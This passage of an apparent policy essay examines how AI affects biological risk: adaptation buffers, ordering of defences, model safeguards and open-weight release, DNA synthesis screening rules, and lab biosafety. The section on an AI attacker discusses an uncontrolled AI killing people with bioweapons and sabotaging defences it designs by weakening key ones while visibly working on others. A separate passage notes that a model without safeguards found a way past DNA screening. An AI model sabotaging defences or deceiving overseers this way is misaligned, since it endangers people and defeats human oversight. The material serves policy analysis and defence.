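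The claim that more people will be able to cause an outbreak is less certain. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August roadmap from RAND, thinks AI could help a range of attackers, from lone individuals to state-backed groups. But Guerra said that most of the dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The laboratory trial with novices also showed that good advice doesn't automatically produce a working virus. The argument holds even if there is only a modest chance that this will change, because an outbreak could do so much harm.

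Defence can also cost far more than attack. After September 11, 2001, the United States spent more than $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose team at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy funds biosecurity work, told 80,000 Hours that a researcher later made a related virus for about $100,000, roughly one ten-thousandth of that amount.

The ratio is much less discouraging for defences that work against any pathogen. Snyder-Beattie (2025), in *The four pillars*, points out that every pathogen has to enter the body physically, so a good barrier works however cleverly the pathogen is designed. Such defences would be useful even without AI. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate of a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years, or about 2.7% a year.

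The four pillars are protective equipment, clean buildings, early detection, and vaccines and drugs. Snyder-Beattie thinks a concerted effort could put the first three in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. They would keep essential workers alive and society running while scientists developed vaccines and drugs. This is the main reason to begin with defences that can be built quickly, even if slower ones would eventually do more good.

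### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why the buffer eventually runs out. A government can track the frontier by watching a few huge data centres. But training keeps getting cheaper, so keeping one dangerous ability from terrorists indefinitely would mean watching more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

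If the buffer for biology is similar to the general estimates, it lasts less than a year. A defence that takes three years would then have to begin at least two years before the dangerous capability appears in any model. Toner suggests gaining time by delaying the release of open copies and improving forecasts of coming capabilities. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

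A moratorium would gain much more time. It would delay the start of the buffer for abilities that no model has yet, and a compute cap like the one in the draft treaty would also make it harder to train open copies of today's closed models.

Extra time is only valuable if defenders use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. SecureBio says this gave defenders time but depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* found that defenders discovered flaws faster but did not fix them faster. Biological defence is likely to be harder, because a government can't distribute immunity like a software update and there may be no single moment when a model clearly becomes dangerous.

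The same reasoning appears in a more general form in work by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them from measures that reduce the harm those capabilities do. A moratorium belongs to the former group. The latter, which they call adaptation, can act at three points:

| Type of adaptation | What it does | A biological example |
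|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or more costly | Checks on who orders DNA |
| Defence | Stops harmful use from causing the initial harm | Masks that prevent the first infections |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after the initial harm | Treatment, and vaccines for people not yet infected |

The biological examples fit Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, though they don't come from the paper. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on AI, because safeguards fail and training gets cheaper. They also warn that society can be very slow to adapt. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well understood.

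### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous capability becomes widely available in year 3 without a moratorium, or in year 10 with one. From then on, it causes an expected 100 units of harm a year. A government can build three defences, whose benefits add together. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Defence | Time to build | Harm prevented per year | Latest start without a moratorium | Latest start with a moratorium |
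|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 year | 30 | Year 2 | Year 9 |
| Medium | 3 years | 20 | Today | Year 7 |
| Slow | 7 years | 40 | Four years ago | Year 3 |

If the government has enough money and staff, it should start all three defences today. Without a moratorium, only the slow defence will be late. It will miss four years in which it could have prevented 40 units of harm a year, or 160 in total.

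In this example, waiting a year before starting would add 60 units to that loss, raising it to 220, because the medium defence would also be a year late and the slow one five years late. With a moratorium, the government could wait three years and lose nothing.

The order matters if one team has to build the defences one after another. The next table gives the loss for each order, meaning the harm that isn't prevented because defences arrive late. For example, building them from quickest to slowest finishes them in years 1, 4 and 11. Without a moratorium, the medium defence is one year late and the slow one eight years late, so the loss is 20 + 320 = 340.

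| Order of building | Loss without a moratorium | Loss with a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, medium, slow | 340 | 40 |
| Medium, quick, slow | 350 | 40 |
| Quick, slow, medium | 360 | 20 |
| Slow, quick, medium | 470 | 20 |
| Medium, slow, quick | 520 | 30 |
| Slow, medium, quick | 540 | 30 |

Without a moratorium, the best order is the quick defence, then the medium one, then the slow one. With a moratorium, the slow defence moves ahead of the medium one, because there is time to finish it before the danger arrives. Starting with the quick defence is best in one case and tied for best in the other.

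A government that doesn't know whether there will be a moratorium should therefore build the quick defence first. It should build the slow defence second only if it thinks a moratorium is more likely than not. A moratorium currently looks unlikely, which favours building the medium defence second.

If the quick defence prevented less than 20 units a year, however, the team would do better to start with the medium one, which would be ready just in time. Building all the defences at once is better still, and without a moratorium it cuts the loss from 340 to 160. The lack of a moratorium is therefore a reason for a bigger budget as well as an earlier start.

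The example leaves out natural pandemics. If these defences also work against them, even a government with a moratorium shouldn't delay starting work for as long as the moratorium allows. On the estimate Snyder-Beattie cites, waiting three years would mean about an 8% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 before work began.

### Would biology be dangerous with a moratorium anyway?

The example also assumes that a moratorium would delay all of the danger, but today's chatbots and most biological AI models would stay in use. Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models, which learn patterns from huge numbers of protein sequences, use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised biological models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that nobody knows how well compute predicts the danger of a biological model, so even a lower compute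 limit might miss the most dangerous ones.

This objection is good against the claim that a moratorium would make biological defence unnecessary, but weaker against the claim that defence is more urgent without one. Suppose half of the danger in the example comes from existing and small models, and arrives in year 3 whatever governments agree. The loss from waiting a year to start all three defences would then be large in both cases, but twice as large without a moratorium (60 units) as with one (30 units).

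It is not known how much general-purpose models add to what attackers can already do with small biological models. If they add little, a moratorium would hardly change the timetable for defence. It would change the timetable a lot if the main danger is a future chatbot that can guide an inexperienced person through a whole project.

### Could AI end up helping defenders more?

Some people instead see biological risk as a reason to advance AI faster. They hope a superintelligent AI acting in humanity's interest could detect any outbreak, design treatments quickly and stop dangerous research.

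There are reasons to expect defenders to do well eventually. Snyder-Beattie argues that checking whether a sequence is dangerous should be easier than designing a dangerous one, so an AI able to disguise a pathogen should also be able to help detect it. Filters also stop pathogens, and heat and ultraviolet light destroy them.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, replies that AI would increase the danger before reducing it. Dickens argues that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. Faster science would bring that knowledge closer even if every AI refused to help with weapons, because it is hard to advance biology without also advancing the dangerous parts. If AI made a century of progress possible in ten years, an attacker might be able to make such a pathogen by 2036, and governments would have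 had much less time to prepare.

Dickens thinks this argument holds whatever the balance between attack and defence, because humanity currently has almost no ability to cause its own extinction with a pathogen, so any such ability would be an increase. The high-risk period would end only when AI was powerful enough to prevent all dangerous research, which might require it to control nearly everything. Getting through that period quickly would reduce biological risk but leave little time to make sure the AI itself was safe.

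Readers raised some good objections. One thought a state with perhaps $100 million could already make a world-ending pathogen, which would mean the present risk is not close to zero. Another pointed out that developers could steer AI towards monitoring and defence instead of speeding up all of biology equally. A third noted that Mythos could find software flaws for defenders to repair before attackers had a similar model.

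The software comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because vaccines take far longer to reach people than software updates, and even those updates can arrive too late. In October, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Dickens makes a convincing case against rushing towards superintelligence to prevent pandemics. But the balance between attack and defence matters more than Dickens allows. It may not change whether the risk rises, but it strongly affects how much, and defences built beforehand could keep the increase small. Dickens's argument also concerns extinction, whereas AI could make ordinary pandemics less deadly, for example by speeding up vaccine design, during the same years in which it made the worst attacks possible.

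### What if the attacker is an AI?

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, an AI that humans no longer control kills almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that such an attack would be much harder than the scenario suggests. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimates what a few defences could do together:

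- cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold;
- telling infected people immediately could cut it threefold;
- strengthening the immune defences of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5.

If the effects multiply, transmission falls 18-fold. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects up to about 18 others, so this reduction would bring the number to one or fewer, and the outbreak would stop growing. The individual figures are rough guesses, and the effects probably overlap, since someone isolating at home no longer benefits from clean air at work.

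Buterin admits that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could fail. Snyder-Beattie also sees biological defence as a possible deterrent. Buterin thinks it would work only if the AI did not control the local authorities that run the defences, could not hack them all at once, and could not persuade people not to defend themselves.

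Those conditions are hard to meet. In the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the AI researcher Abram Demski objected that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better plan than any humans can imagine. By then AI would also be designing the defences, and it could omit or weaken the ones that mattered. Kokotajlo added that it could avoid suspicion by putting visible effort into the other defences.

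Tom Davidson, another participant, was more hopeful. He said human experts could draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defences and compare it with the AI's list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, its developers would have reason to suspect the AI. He conceded that a company might not make the effort.

The possibility of sabotage is a further reason to build simple defences early, since an AI can't interfere with the production of masks that were stockpiled before it existed. But biological defence is a poor substitute for keeping AI under control, because it can reduce only one of the dangers from uncontrolled AI. Masks wouldn't protect against a hostile AI that used a different weapon. Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to produce at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against, so they want to prevent superintelligence rather than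 adapt to it. Toner likewise doesn't expect adaptation buffers to solve the problem of AI takeover.

### Does preparing for fast AI make a halt less likely?

Supporters of a moratorium might worry that better defences will give politicians an excuse not to stop AI. A government could easily buy some masks and announce that it had dealt with AI risk. Some opponents of strict controls already accept that misuse is a problem but reject the strongest remedies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that such measures are extraordinarily costly.

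It is just as reasonable to worry that a long campaign for a moratorium could take money and attention from biological defence, and leave people with neither if it failed. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that efforts to keep advanced models away from attackers may take money and attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

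Governments can pay for both kinds of measure, as they do in climate policy. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to a warmer world and most of the rest to reducing emissions. Early biological defence also needs relatively little money. Snyder-Beattie's budget of $1 billion is about 0.15% of what the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters this year.

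If better defences made biological attacks much less dangerous, they would rightly weaken that reason for a moratorium. They would barely affect the main reason, which is that developers may lose control of AI. Good defences would therefore weaken the arguments of campaigners who rely heavily on the danger of AI-assisted bioterrorism more than the arguments of those whose main concern is control. Buterin supports both defence and slowing AI development, and notes that some of the secure hardware needed for defence could also help to verify a treaty.

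### Which priorities hold either way?

A defence is worth starting now, with or without a moratorium, if it works against both natural outbreaks and pathogens nobody has predicted, and stays useful for a long time. Some of the reusable masks in Snyder-Beattie's plan can last 20 years in storage, so a government would lose little by buying them too early. It could lose much more on a drug that expires quickly, or one designed for a threat that never appears.

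Governments also need people who can judge what AI models can do in biology. A commentary in Lawfare urged the US government to hire more technical staff and standardise its evaluation of open models before the next dangerous capability arrives. The same staff would be useful under a moratorium, because somebody would have to decide which biological models to exempt.

The choice between speed and cost depends more on whether there is a moratorium. Without one, it makes sense for a government to fund several projects at once, accept that some will fail, and prioritize those that will be ready within a few years. With a reliable moratorium, it could fund fewer projects at once and put more of its money into slow research with a larger eventual benefit. It would still need a plan in case the moratorium ended early, since a country could withdraw or cheat.

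One way to handle the uncertainty is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger which response. About 25 experts at a 2025 workshop in Paris strongly supported such "if-then" rules, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. For example, a government could promise to distribute masks or tighten access to certain laboratory services if a model passed a specified test. Such rules suit measures that take weeks or months. But if the adaptation buffer is shorter than a year, a seven-year programme that began only after a frontier model passed such a test would finish at least six years too late.

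## What can be controlled at AI models and DNA suppliers?

Two kinds of control can stop misuse before anyone makes anything dangerous. AI developers can limit what their models will help with and who can use them. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order can check what customers are ordering and who they are. These supplier checks, called synthesis screening, also work against people who never use AI. Both controls can be used without a moratorium, and a cap on training compute would not replace either.

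### Testing a model before release

The leading American developers test new models for dangerous biological abilities, and some also let outsiders test them. SecureBio had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filters switched off. SecureBio found that the model beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests. The model also did well on longer tasks it carried out as an agent, though those results were less conclusive.

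Testing a model with its filters switched off shows what it can do, but testers also need the public version to learn what an ordinary user could get from it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both versions. The launch version set new records on three of four knowledge tests. The version without safeguards also found a way past certain DNA screening systems, although SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to use.

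AI developers often decide what outside evaluators may test, and SecureBio points out that nothing obliges a company to fix the problems evaluators find.

### Refusals, filters and missing data

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many harmless and dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining the dangerous ones. This training changes the model's parameters. Most developers also use classifiers, separate models that read the user's request, the answer or both, and block anything that looks too dangerous. A classifier runs on the developer's servers, so the company can improve it without retraining the main model.

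These safeguards can be stricter for some users than for others. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also retried old jailbreaks to check that its fixes still worked, and used automated attacks to look for new ones.

Deciding which requests a model should refuse is hard because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about how a virus enters cells. A strict filter therefore blocks useful work, but loosening it lets some dangerous requests through. xAI expects hostile and helpful uses to become harder to distinguish as models grow more capable and autonomous.

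Another approach is to keep hazardous information out of the training data, as Evo's developers did. OpenAI did not specifically train its life-science model on virology, and *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the model scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.5 Pro on tests related to biological threats. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in other ways.

Developers can leave data out of a biological AI model's training more easily than out of a chatbot's, because a chatbot learns from an enormous mixture of text. Some scientists therefore want to restrict access to the small share of new biological data that would teach a model most about making pathogens more dangerous, and keep the rest open. This would do little about data that people have already published and copied.

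### Checking who is asking

Many legitimate scientists need AI capabilities that would be risky to give to everyone. With managed access, a developer offers these capabilities only to people whose identity, employer and purpose it has checked. Axios reported that Anthropic already withholds protein design and some other research biology capabilities from general users of its most capable model.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra argues for managed access instead of blanket prohibitions. Guerra cites a precedent in human genetics, where researchers apply for access to genome data that would endanger people's privacy if anyone could download it.

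Checks on customers have to go beyond what an account claims. Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. A developer would learn much more from verifying a user's laboratory than from looking up an IP address.

Managed access is harder to arrange for biological AI models. Many come from universities, which publish them so that other scientists can check and improve them. A university group would have to host the model, vet applicants and keep records, probably without staff for any of those jobs. A reasonable compromise would leave most biological models open and reserve managed access for the few that could help someone enhance a pathogen. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also recommends filtering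 the inputs and outputs of biological design tools and rewarding people who report safety flaws.

### What open release undoes

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model, which an open-weight release gives up.

| Safeguard | What happens after an open-weight release |
|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Still useful beforehand, but the developer cannot withdraw the model if a later test goes badly |
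| Leaving out hazardous data | Partly survives, though further training can restore some of the knowledge |
| Refusal training | Users can remove it |
| Classifiers | Users can run the model without them |
| Customer checks and managed access | Anyone can obtain a copy |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer sees nothing on a private computer |

Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found them comparable in capability to frontier models. Removing their safeguards was "trivial and low-cost". Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist tampering, but Guerra is not sure they will ever succeed.

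Suppose the safeguards on a closed model stop 80% of dangerous projects, and DNA screening stops 80% of the rest. Then 4% get through. If attackers can use an equally good open model without safeguards, 20% get through, five times as many. These numbers are illustrative, and 4% is probably too low, because someone skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the other. Still, as open models become more capable, the defences depend more on DNA suppliers.

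Open models let scientists work without sending private data to a company, and they let outsiders study how a model behaves. Because of these benefits, deciding case by case whether to release each model makes more sense than a general ban, but it requires good tests and someone with the authority to act on the results.

### Two plans for the missing institutions

SecureBio wants the US government to build what it calls biosecurity assurance infrastructure before a model with dangerous biological abilities appears. It fears a repeat of June, when the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable. Its plan has three parts:

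- Independent evaluators would test the biological abilities of every model that the government buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models and fixed the problems would get some protection from lawsuits.
- Evaluators would use standard tests, so that a score meant the same thing for every model. One existing test, BioTIER, checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests even in disguise while still answering harmless ones.
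- Unverified users would not get advanced biological capabilities by default, under one national standard instead of each company's own policy.

SecureBio does this kind of testing itself, so it would probably gain work from the plan. The proposals are still sensible. Protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to look for problems they might otherwise prefer not to find. But a condition on government purchases would not bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes an open-weight model. SecureBio also leaves open who would declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold and what should happen next. The laboratory trial with novices calls for caution here, because good scores on written tests did not lead to clear success in laboratory work.

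RAND's August strategy is broader and concerns events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra explained in a podcast from RAND (2026) that AI could contribute to such an event by helping people acquire biological weapons or get around controls on materials, or by designing agents that do not exist in nature. In its summary of the strategy, RAND (2026) lists nine layers of defence. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive ones. Two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring AI use in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. Another screens customers and products. The other three aim to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response to an outbreak and the ability to identify who caused it.

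Sharing information about requests is important because an attacker could ask one chatbot for advice, use a second for design and buy materials from several suppliers. Each company might see only an ambiguous request, even if the requests together would be a clear warning. RAND doesn't expect access controls to stop a state weapons programme, which has its own experts and laboratories, but they are much more promising against individuals and small groups. RAND also finds that several of the layers of control lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

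The companies do not claim that model safeguards are enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls its list of these safeguards preliminary and also wants society-wide measures.

### How suppliers screen a DNA order

Most biologists no longer assemble long stretches of DNA letter by letter. They upload a sequence to a supplier's website, and the finished DNA arrives by post. A careful supplier handles an order like this:

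1. The customer submits the sequence, along with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It also translates the DNA into the protein it encodes and compares that, because quite different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein.
3. If a match is close enough, the software flags the order.
4. Staff check who the customer is, whether the institution is real and whether the stated purpose makes sense.
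5. The supplier makes the DNA, asks for more information or refuses the order.

Suppose a university laboratory orders part of a flu gene to develop a vaccine. The supplier's screening software flags the order, an employee confirms that the laboratory works on flu and has suitable facilities, and the DNA ships a little late. The supplier should not fill the same order from a new customer with a home address. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the risk depends on who is ordering and why, as well as on the sequence.

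Concern about such orders goes back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening software to private efforts in the mid-2000s. Many large suppliers have since joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common procedure, but nobody outside the group enforces it. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls it "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

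### The flaw that Microsoft found

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, October 2, 2025) reported that screening software could not reliably detect dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The Microsoft-led team worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

The researchers treated the flaw much like a software security hole, telling only the people who could fix it until a patch was out. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, they worked with the makers of screening software for ten months on the patch, which went to DNA suppliers worldwide before the paper appeared. The patch greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work, but it did not catch everything.

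In July 2026, most of the same researchers published a harder test, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that patched screening software is effective against today's widely used protein design tools. It also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that the design tools struggle to produce a protein that both works and escapes detection. Other researchers have to apply to see the paper's most sensitive data.

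The July paper also warns that all the tested software still relies on some resemblance to known threats, and a better design tool could eventually produce threats without that resemblance. The alternative is software that predicts what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful, and physical rules that a model can learn determine which ones. Such software would start with toxins, the easiest case, and move on to more complicated abilities of pathogens. As of July, Wittmann and colleagues knew of no such software ready to screen real orders.

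### From resemblance to function

The US government tried to write this shift into its rules before the software existed. Under its 2024 framework, scientists with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. At first, suppliers had to look for sequences similar to those on a government list. From October 13, 2026, they would also have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, according to Ram (2026) in the legal publication Law360. That same month, the minimum length their software was supposed to handle would fall from 200 nucleotides, or DNA letters, to 50.

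The date probably changed little in practice, because eleven days earlier the government had still not issued the guidance meant to explain the new standard. The framework's future was also in doubt because a May 2025 executive order had directed agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes.

The replacement came on November 5, about 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes:

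- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must write the standards, verify the screening software and test suppliers with simulated attacks.
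- A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against the whole institution.

NIST will also maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences count as dangerous. It will therefore largely determine how far screening moves from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does.

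Previously, suppliers could declare that they complied without being checked, so verification is a big improvement. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. The best open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by less than 340 days.

Its largest gap is that it applies only to buyers with federal money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening, and the people most likely to misuse DNA presumably don't depend on federal funding. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, since running two systems would be awkward, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to screen.

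*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes experts who welcomed the policy but found other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on funding. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts funding NIST first among its recommendations.

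### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A law could cover every supplier. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton, joined by Democrat Amy Klobuchar, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, and would give NIST a place to test new biosecurity tools (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

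Both bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them within weeks. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, with binding rules due a year later. On that schedule, the rules would probably not cover private buyers until 2028.

Mandatory screening and record-keeping for DNA synthesis have unusually broad support. On June 3, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for both. Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies give up little by supporting a rule that mainly burdens another industry. The DNA makers' signatures are more impressive, although those companies already screen and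 would benefit if their cheaper competitors had to do the same.

Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, the European Commission proposed binding duties in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, and New Zealand has proposed its own framework. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises all these efforts and the American one for relying too much on lists of known pathogens.

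About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so an attacker could look for a supplier not bound by US rules. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that screening could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to meet US standards to keep their US customers. This would not affect a foreign company that sells only in its own country.

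ChinaTalk recommends that the US and China include screening of DNA orders in their AI talks. That looks much more achievable than a moratorium. Neither country would have to slow its AI companies, both would be safer, and each could test the other's suppliers by placing suspicious orders to see whether they were filled.

### Cost, false alarms and benchtop machines

Screening takes staff time, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Gammack warns that a supplier that skips screening may win the order instead. A rule that applied to every supplier would remove most of that advantage, so this is an argument more against voluntary screening than against screening itself. Software costs are also falling. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated system that keeps customers' sequences private. Someone would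 still have to pay the people who investigate flagged orders.

Big companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals, which Hopkins lists as a risk. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards are the best protection against this, because a company can't negotiate an easier version for itself. That seems right if the standards require results, such as catching test orders, rather than procedures that only large firms can afford.

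False alarms are a harder problem because almost every customer is honest. The share of flagged orders that are really malicious is:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of orders that are malicious, d is the chance that the software flags a malicious order, and f is the chance that it flags a harmless one. Suppose one order in 100,000 is malicious, and the software flags 95% of malicious orders and 1% of harmless ones. Staff would then investigate about 1,000 harmless orders for every 100,000 received, and only about one flag in 1,050 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would improve that to about one in 106.

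These figures are illustrative, but they show why a flag should lead to an inquiry rather than automatic refusal. Tired staff who have cleared a thousand harmless orders may approve the next one without checking it properly. Shorter sequences cause more false alarms, because a short piece of a dangerous gene is more likely to match something harmless too. In the July study, one of the four original programs flagged too many harmless sequences, while another missed too many dangerous ones. The makers of both had better versions, so the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats can be improved. Suppliers could also clear trusted laboratories in advance, which would spare honest customers much of the delay.

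Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory print its own DNA, so it could bypass suppliers. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The free screening system also works with such machines. But Gronvall points out that the policy does not cover the many machines already in laboratories, and it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer replacements. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that they know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

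All three work at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds much of this work. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen, the three also want to keep attackers from finding out which ones. They say that AI agents and new ways of assembling DNA already require changes to current screening methods, and that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

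### Connecting models to suppliers

A DNA supplier usually sees a sequence without knowing how the customer designed it. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues at RAND, 2026) proposes sending a record of the design process with the sequence. The design software would log each step, link the entries so that nobody could alter one without leaving a trace, and sign the log with a key stored in the computer's hardware. A supplier could then see whether an unfamiliar protein came from, for example, a documented search for a cancer drug.

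The technology for audit trails already exists in other industries. Berke and colleagues think the larger obstacles are that nobody runs the shared system, the paperwork would burden some researchers more than others, and few institutions have staff who could review the logs. An attacker using an open model could also omit the log. An audit trail would therefore do more to help honest customers show they are legitimate than to expose dishonest ones, at least until most suppliers expected to see one. That would still be valuable, because clearing honest orders quickly would leave staff more time for suspicious ones.

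## What should change in laboratory safety and research oversight?

A DNA supplier's checks end when the order ships. After that, safety depends on the laboratory that receives it. The rules for laboratories mostly assume that a scientist is working at a bench with an organism that someone has already classified, and AI makes both assumptions less reliable.

### How laboratories contain dangerous organisms

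Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of E. coli | Open benches, gloves, handwashing |
| 2 | Salmonella | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | Double doors, air that flows inward, cabinets for all work with the organism |
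| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone, with air-supplied suits or fully sealed cabinets |

Organisms are classified separately into four risk groups, based on how badly they harm people and whether treatments exist. The choice of biosafety level starts with the risk group but also depends on the experiment. For example, growing a large volume of a bacterium may call for more protection than looking at it under a microscope.

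At American institutions with NIH funding, a biosafety committee oversees work with genetically modified organisms, under guidelines first issued after the Asilomar conference. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. It reviews containment, facilities and staff training for a project as a whole, and does not normally look at each genetic sequence.

Whether laboratory work gets extra scrutiny depends on lists. Laboratories that hold pathogens or toxins on the federal "select agent" list, which includes anthrax and Ebola, must register with the government, and their staff must pass security checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States has no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent programme. Other oversight is a mixture of narrower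 laws, federal guidance and self-governance.

### The OpenAI–Ginkgo experiment

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a laboratory in which GPT-5 designed the experiments and robots in Boston carried out most of them. The goal was to make protein more cheaply without living cells, using a mixture of DNA, cell extract and chemicals. The test protein was harmless and glows green, so its brightness shows how much the mixture has produced.

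GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, and software rejected any that the robots could not make. The robots combined the ingredients, incubated them and measured the glow. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. This went on for six rounds over six months.

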